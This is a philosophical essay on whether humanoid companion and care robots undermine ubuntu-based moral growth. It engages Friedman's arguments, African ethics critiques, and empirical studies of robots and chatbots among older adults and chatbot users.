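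They also give inconsistent reasons for their one exception to saving humans first, which is that they would save Klara before Hitler. In the first paper they attribute this to considerations other than moral status. In the reply they say that Klara is a person and people who commit genocide are not. The second explanation makes a human being's standing depend on good character, which is a major concession to make for an imaginary case.

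### Does reciprocity need feeling?

Friedman asks what makes Chuck a better person, while the others ask what people would owe to a robot. An answer to one question need not settle the other, since a robot like Adam might be able to suffer, and so deserve protection, without being anyone's friend. Friedman could therefore accept most of what Wareham says about status, and Jecker and her co-authors could agree with Friedman that Chuck gains nothing morally from Harmony as it is today.

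The real disagreement is about a future robot that behaves like Klara but feels nothing. Friedman would deny that anyone could have a humane relationship with it, because it would feel no concern in return. Jecker and her co-authors think it could commune with people. They cite Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley, who argue that care depends on the carer's expressive behaviour, not on any inner emotion. If that is right, Friedman's second premise is false of such a robot, and living with it might help someone become fully human.

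Jecker and her co-authors consider the objection that an unfeeling Klara would only act as if she were compassionate. They reply that nobody properly understands consciousness, that many African thinkers do not require it for personhood, and that people have duties to their ancestors, who are not sentient. They add that Western environmental philosophers value species and ecosystems for their own sake. These replies show at most that something without feelings can matter morally, not that it can be compassionate. A river may deserve protection even though it cannot be a loyal friend, and the ancestors, unlike a robot, were once people who cared about their families.

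Klara is also a poor test case, because she narrates the novel. Readers follow her hopes and worries for three hundred pages and naturally assume she has an inner life. If they learned that she had none, many would probably feel that Josie had been more alone than she seemed.

Friedman's position is more plausible, but ubuntu alone does not establish it. Jecker and her co-authors start from the same saying about becoming a person through other persons, and conclude that conduct is enough. Friedman needs a separate argument that mutual feeling is essential, and she doesn't give one.

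### African ethics and the contrast with the West

Jecker and her co-authors also wanted to correct a geographic imbalance in AI ethics. They cite Anna Jobin and colleagues' 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, in which the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the principles. No African or South American country appeared except through international bodies.

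Yilma (2025) reports in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named ubuntu in a 2021 resolution on AI. UNESCO's recommendation of the same year has a passage on interconnected societies, which its drafters included partly to reflect ubuntu. But of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda), only Benin's contains anything similar, and it never uses the word "ubuntu". Yilma doubts that ubuntu is an ethic for the whole continent, or that it is clear enough to guide developers in what to build. The first doubt does not affect Friedman's argument, which requires ubuntu to be sound but does not require it to be widespread. She partly answers the second by naming three marks of a humane relationship and checking a robot against them.

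In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) tries to say what ubuntu would change in practice. He argues that companies in individualistic societies design robots to serve one person's wishes, such as a lonely city-dweller's wish for companionship. An "Ubuntu robot" would instead belong to a group and take its goals from what "we" think needs doing. It might be physically the same machine, but people would use it differently and it would play a different part in their shared life. He expects little interest in companion robots in communities where people still find company among their neighbours.

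On this view, Chuck's road trip is wrong partly because Harmony's makers built it for one man. Friedman might be quite happy with a robot that a whole village used to arrange visits and shared meals, as long as nobody regarded it as a member of the village. Coeckelbergh, a European philosopher, thinks the West needs such ideas more than Africa does. He recognises the danger of romanticising ubuntu or using it to "spice up" Western culture, and acknowledges that urban life has already made many African societies more individualistic.

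He also concedes that Western thought has relational strands, including the ethics of care and communitarian philosophy, and Jecker and her co-authors cite feminist and disability scholars who ground personhood in relationships. Friedman's contrast with Western individualism therefore applies to only one strand of Western philosophy. The traditions can even agree about robots, since Hornsby's Aristotelian case against robot friendship is close to Friedman's objection.

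Ubuntu should not be equated with the ethics of care. In *Theorising African Feminist Ethics*, Omotoso (2025) complains that scholars often apply care ethics uncritically across cultures, although it draws largely on experience in the global north. At a University of Cape Town webinar, Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa rejected treating Africa as a place where AI does harm and never as a source of criticism, according to the university's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025).

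Writers who draw on African thought can still use it superficially. Nyamnjoh (2025) describes a common pattern in *Beyond a buzzword* in which authors list the ethical problems of AI, introduce ubuntu as a counterweight, praise solidarity and care, and stop there. Nyamnjoh suggests asking what ubuntu is "allowed to do" in an argument.

Friedman's first premise and the duty to grow morally both rest on ubuntu. Her practical advice depends on it less, since someone could recommend designing humanoid robots carefully and keeping up with friends without drawing on ubuntu.

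Nyamnjoh praises Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) for criticising ubuntu from within African feminist ethics. They warn that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can keep women marginalised. They also point out that the mines and electronic waste sites on which AI depends often displace or harm women who farm and care for others in rural communities. An ethic of communal harmony can hide this harm if the people harmed are expected to keep the peace.

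Friedman has a partial answer, because equality is one of her marks of a humane relationship. A marriage in which the wife serves and the husband decides would not count as humane, however harmonious it looked. But the duty she describes, to enter more deeply into community, could still fall unevenly. If families respond to her worry about robots by giving elderly relatives more human company, but leave that work to daughters, the women will bear the burden of everyone else's moral growth.

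## What does the argument imply for companion and care robots, and does crowding out happen?

Friedman objects to a robot only where it keeps someone from other people, so her argument does not condemn companion robots in general. A robot can replace a person's human company, add to it, or help that person return to it. The same robot may do any of these, depending on how people use it.

An invented case illustrates the difference. Thandi is 82, lives alone in Durban and spends ten hours a week with other people: six with her daughter, three at church and one with a neighbour. Her daughter buys her a humanoid robot that chats and reminds her to take her pills.

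Suppose Thandi finds the robot easier company, gives up church and stops seeing the neighbour, so her ten hours with other people fall to six. This is the crowding out Friedman fears. On her account, no amount of conversation with the robot makes up for the four lost hours, and Thandi is also neglecting her duty to enter more deeply into community.

The total could also fall to six because the daughter, reassured about the pills, cuts her visits from six hours to two. Thandi loses just as much company, but she has not turned away from anyone. This case fits Friedman's definition of crowding out poorly, because the definition concerns people whose own dealings with a robot lead them to see less of others. The daughter also loses one of her chances to grow morally, which came from looking after her mother.

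If Thandi still spends ten hours with other people, the robot has probably replaced the television. Talking to it doesn't make her more fully human, but she loses no opportunity to become so, and Friedman has little to object to. Friedman might still worry about how Thandi behaves during those ten hours, if talking to a machine that never contradicts her has made her curt with the neighbour.

The hours might instead rise to thirteen, because the grandchildren send messages through the robot and then start to visit. Friedman's argument would count in favour of a robot like this. As with Kaspar, the moral growth would happen in the extra time with people.

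Hours spent with other people are a crude measure, since an hour with a carer who washes Thandi in silence counts the same as an hour with her daughter. Her total can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as her neighbour moving away in the month it arrives. To find out whether robots crowd people out, researchers have to compare people who get a robot with similar people who don't.

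### Trials with older people

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, made that comparison in and around Tokyo. They randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over, all living alone, to four weeks with a robot called BOCCO emo or to a control group. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and nearly all were women. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. Both groups had about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives before the trial, and about as many after it.

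The trial found no crowding out but was too small to exclude it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about eight fewer contacts a month to about eight more, and eight is roughly a fifth of the participants' usual total. Four weeks may also be too short for anyone to drift away from their friends.

A further difficulty in applying the result to Friedman is that human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies. Relatives could also speak through it by typing on a phone, and one woman of 89 was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren this way. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably extend to other social robots. That may be true of loneliness, but on Friedman's account the operators matter a great deal, because a widow who confided in BOCCO emo reached someone who could feel for her. The robot is also a small tabletop device that looks nothing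 like Harmony, although Murayama and Takase call it "humanoid".

In a later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) pooled results from 67 participants, including members of the control group who received the robot afterwards. Loneliness fell further among people who had less social contact beforehand. They present this as a hypothesis for future trials, not as evidence that the robot helps such people more. If a larger trial confirmed the pattern, robots would most help people like the widower, who have little human company to lose.

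Most research on companion robots measures loneliness rather than human contact. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies of older adults, found an average reduction in loneliness of about 0.6 standard deviations, though only eight of the studies had a control group. But Thandi could feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, and the relief might remove the discomfort that used to make her go to church. Friedman would not count that as a success, though a health researcher might.

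*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. The study reported benefits for social isolation, loneliness and depression. Another study in the review, of a robot called Hyodol, found no statistically significant change in loneliness or depression.

Very little of this evidence concerns humanoid robots. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, lists three studies of robot pets and one of a humanoid, a case study of a robot called KaKa. There appears to be no trial of how a lifelike robot such as Harmony affects the time its owner spends with other people.

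### Robotic touch

Older people do not always prefer more human contact. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, analysed interviews with 67 people in Switzerland about the robot Pepper: 27 older people, 23 professional carers and 17 family carers. Many found the robot cold and doubted that anyone could have a relationship with it. But one older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of carers, because she was uncomfortable with so many people seeing her in that state.

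Mihailov and Wangmo argue that "human" has a descriptive sense and a normative one, much as a "painter" can be anyone who paints for a living or someone committed to painting well. Carers who mock or ignore a resident are human only in the descriptive sense. Friedman makes nearly the same distinction between being biologically human and being fully human, so she should not count all human contact as a humane relationship. She could accept the robot bath if it spares the woman humiliation and doesn't affect the woman's other relationships.

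They also distinguish reduced contact from emotional neglect. Children in Romanian orphanages under Ceaușescu, whom nobody held or played with, suffered terribly, but this does not show that every reduction in contact does harm. They consider less contact acceptable as long as a person still has enough for their well-being. Friedman would probably want more than that, because someone could be content with very little company and still miss chances to grow morally.

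It is hard to decide in advance which human contact a person can spare. One older person in Mihailov and Wangmo's study saw no problem with a robot bringing food and tablets. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, which also draws on Swiss interviews about Pepper, an older man said he valued the people who brought his food because they got to know each other after a while. If a manager had automated his meal deliveries as a purely practical task, he would have lost some of that contact.

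The interviews record what people think of robots, so they cannot show how having one affects people's contact with others. They offer some support for Friedman's focus on humanlike machines. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, some only children caring for their parents from a distance preferred devices that did not look human, because these seemed less threatening to the human connection.

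### Chatbot users

Researchers have studied displacement more closely among chatbot users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it for longer each day were socialising less with people by the end, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had socialised at the start.

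This is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose friends had gone away for the month might have chatted more as a result. Socialising also fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no control group that didn't use a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the time of year.

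The trial randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot with an expressive, emotionally engaging voice, while others only typed. For the same amount of use, the voice group socialised slightly more, though the difference could be chance. They also spent longer with the chatbot, about six minutes a day against four. Friedman expects the danger to grow as machines become more humanlike. This result doesn't clearly support her, but the trial tested only a voice, without a face or body.

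Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group that didn't use a chatbot, which Fang and colleagues lacked. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. This is better evidence on cause and effect, but ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends. The result may not hold for people who spend much more time with a robot, such as Chuck, who takes Harmony on road trips.

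Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, which fits Friedman's emphasis on anthropomorphism. But they measured the size of the impact, regardless of whether it was good or bad, and did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The first association was small. Participants whose engagement was one standard deviation higher spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people. Zhang and colleagues asked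 about in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen or had been low all along.

They add that when someone turns from friends to an AI companion, the friends lose company too. Friedman concentrates on the moral growth of the person with the robot, but the friends' loss is especially important under ubuntu. If people become persons through one another, Chuck's withdrawal would also deprive others of what they might have gained from him.

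Some people describe being drawn away from other people. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults, said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Others seem to feel closer to people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study whose participants felt less lonely and more connected to their university than a group given no intervention.

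An average effect near zero could hide both kinds of change. Friedman worries about isolated cases, so a trial in which most people's contacts hold steady does not refute her. But she then needs to show that such cases occur and that the machine caused them. So far, the evidence is mostly correlations and personal accounts from people using software without a robot body.

### African arguments about chatbots, care robots and sex robots

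Friedman imagines someone choosing a robot over people. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, is also concerned with people who have no choice. As companies and public services automate, Naidoo fears a "relational apartheid" in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while richer people still deal with people. In an article republished by Stuff, Naidoo gives the example of customers who must get past a chatbot before they can speak to a person, and thinks something similar could happen in healthcare and education.

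Naidoo's reasons for preferring people resemble Friedman's. A chatbot can console a lonely student, but it cannot be vulnerable in return, forgive, or be forgiven. Naidoo therefore wants companies to present AI as a tool, not a companion, and wants AI to support human professionals in sensitive settings.

Where there are too few nurses, however, the alternative to a machine may be no care at all. One family carer in Mihailov and Wangmo's study thought people might one day be very happy to have a robot's care instead of none. Naidoo accepts that AI may help in such places, but fears that everyone will come to see its use there as normal. It seems better to respond to that risk by continuing to press for more nurses than by withholding the machine in the meantime.

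*Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective*, a 2024 doctoral thesis from the University of Pretoria, bases dignity on the capacity to be a subject or object of communal relationships. It concludes that some uses of AI in healthcare and warfare clearly undermine dignity while others enhance it. By this standard, a care home that left Thandi alone with a robot all week would fail to respect her capacity for relationships, while a robot that helped her get dressed in time for visitors would support it.

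Ugar (2023), in *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body*, objects to sex robots regardless of how much human company their users have. Ugar argues that in much sub-Saharan thought the human body is sacred and has inalienable dignity, so copying it as an object for sexual use is wrong. Ugar adds that the designs reinforce gender stereotypes and narrow standards of beauty. On this view, Harmony would be objectionable even if Chuck saw his friends more often than before, and so would a sex robot that helped a trauma survivor return to human relationships.

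Other African critics object that sex is a private matter between people, or that its main purpose is procreation. Ugar does not fully accept the procreation argument, because it favours heterosexual couples.

The argument from sacredness needs an account of why copying a body wrongs anybody, since sculptors and makers of medical mannequins do it too. Ugar answers partly that sex robots exist only to satisfy desire, and partly that their users may come to treat human partners as objects too. Ugar admits having no empirical evidence for the second claim. Someone who already regards the body as sacred may not need such evidence, but for others the case depends heavily on it.

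Ugar also worries that users will neglect their communities and the social interaction that people need to achieve moral excellence. This is very close to Friedman's argument, and evidence for it is similarly scarce.

### Can treating robots well make people better?

In her 2022 paper, Friedman argues that relationships with robots cannot make people more fully human. In *Granting negative rights to humanoid robots* (2023), she argues that mistreating robots could make people worse. She proposes rights against interference, such as freedom from violence or discrimination, for the sake of human beings and not necessarily for the sake of the robots. Because people relate to humanoid robots much as they do to one another, she fears that cruelty to robots would damage people's character and, collectively, society's "moral fibre".

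The remedy may not have to be a right. A law could forbid people to torture lifelike robots in public without giving the robots rights, just as laws protect monuments. Rights might even worsen the problem Friedman began with. If the law protected Harmony from discrimination, Chuck would have another reason to think of Harmony as somebody, and he might see less reason to look for a human partner.

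Friedman's 2025 paper, *Artefacts of Change*, considers how humanoid robots may alter three kinds of relationship, including our relationships with technology and with each other. The robots challenge the view that a machine is only ever a tool. They may also crowd people out and encourage the idea that a relationship is for satisfying one's preferences, which no human partner can do perfectly. Friedman cites the philosopher Dylan Evans, who thinks a perfectly faithful robot would disappoint us anyway, because we want a partner who is free to leave but chooses to stay.

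Her third concern is how people understand themselves. As machines come to look and act human, people may search for some other trait that makes them special, or begin to think of themselves as machines. Friedman compares this with scientists who studied rats and then applied their findings to humans.

An experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite suggests that the worry is plausible. People who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects. Nobody in the experiment mistreated a robot, so negative rights for robots would not have prevented the effect.

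Friedman does not assume that all these changes are bad. She quotes the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who sees an instinct to be kind in people's feelings for robots. If cruelty to a robot can damage someone's character, kindness to one might improve it.

Friedman reports that Robert Sparrow sees an asymmetry: treating robots immorally harms our character, but we cannot actually treat robots well. One defense of this view is that cruelty can lie in what a person enjoys, while kindness has to benefit someone. If Chuck kicked Harmony for fun, his enjoyment would be cruel even though Harmony felt nothing, but covering Harmony with a blanket on a cold night would not be kind, because it would not make anyone warmer.

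Mark Coeckelbergh has written a reply to Sparrow. The asymmetry has an obvious problem if the question is about habits. A nursing student who practises on a mannequin may become gentler with patients, although the mannequin gains nothing. If bad habits carry over from robots to people, some good ones probably do too. Friedman's case for negative rights relies on bad habits carrying over, so she cannot easily dismiss the possibility that good ones do.

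But she can accept it without giving up her 2022 argument. The student's gentleness matters morally because of the patients she later treats. Much would then depend on what people can practise with a robot. Chuck might get used to speaking tenderly, but he would learn little about patience or forgiveness from a machine built to please him.
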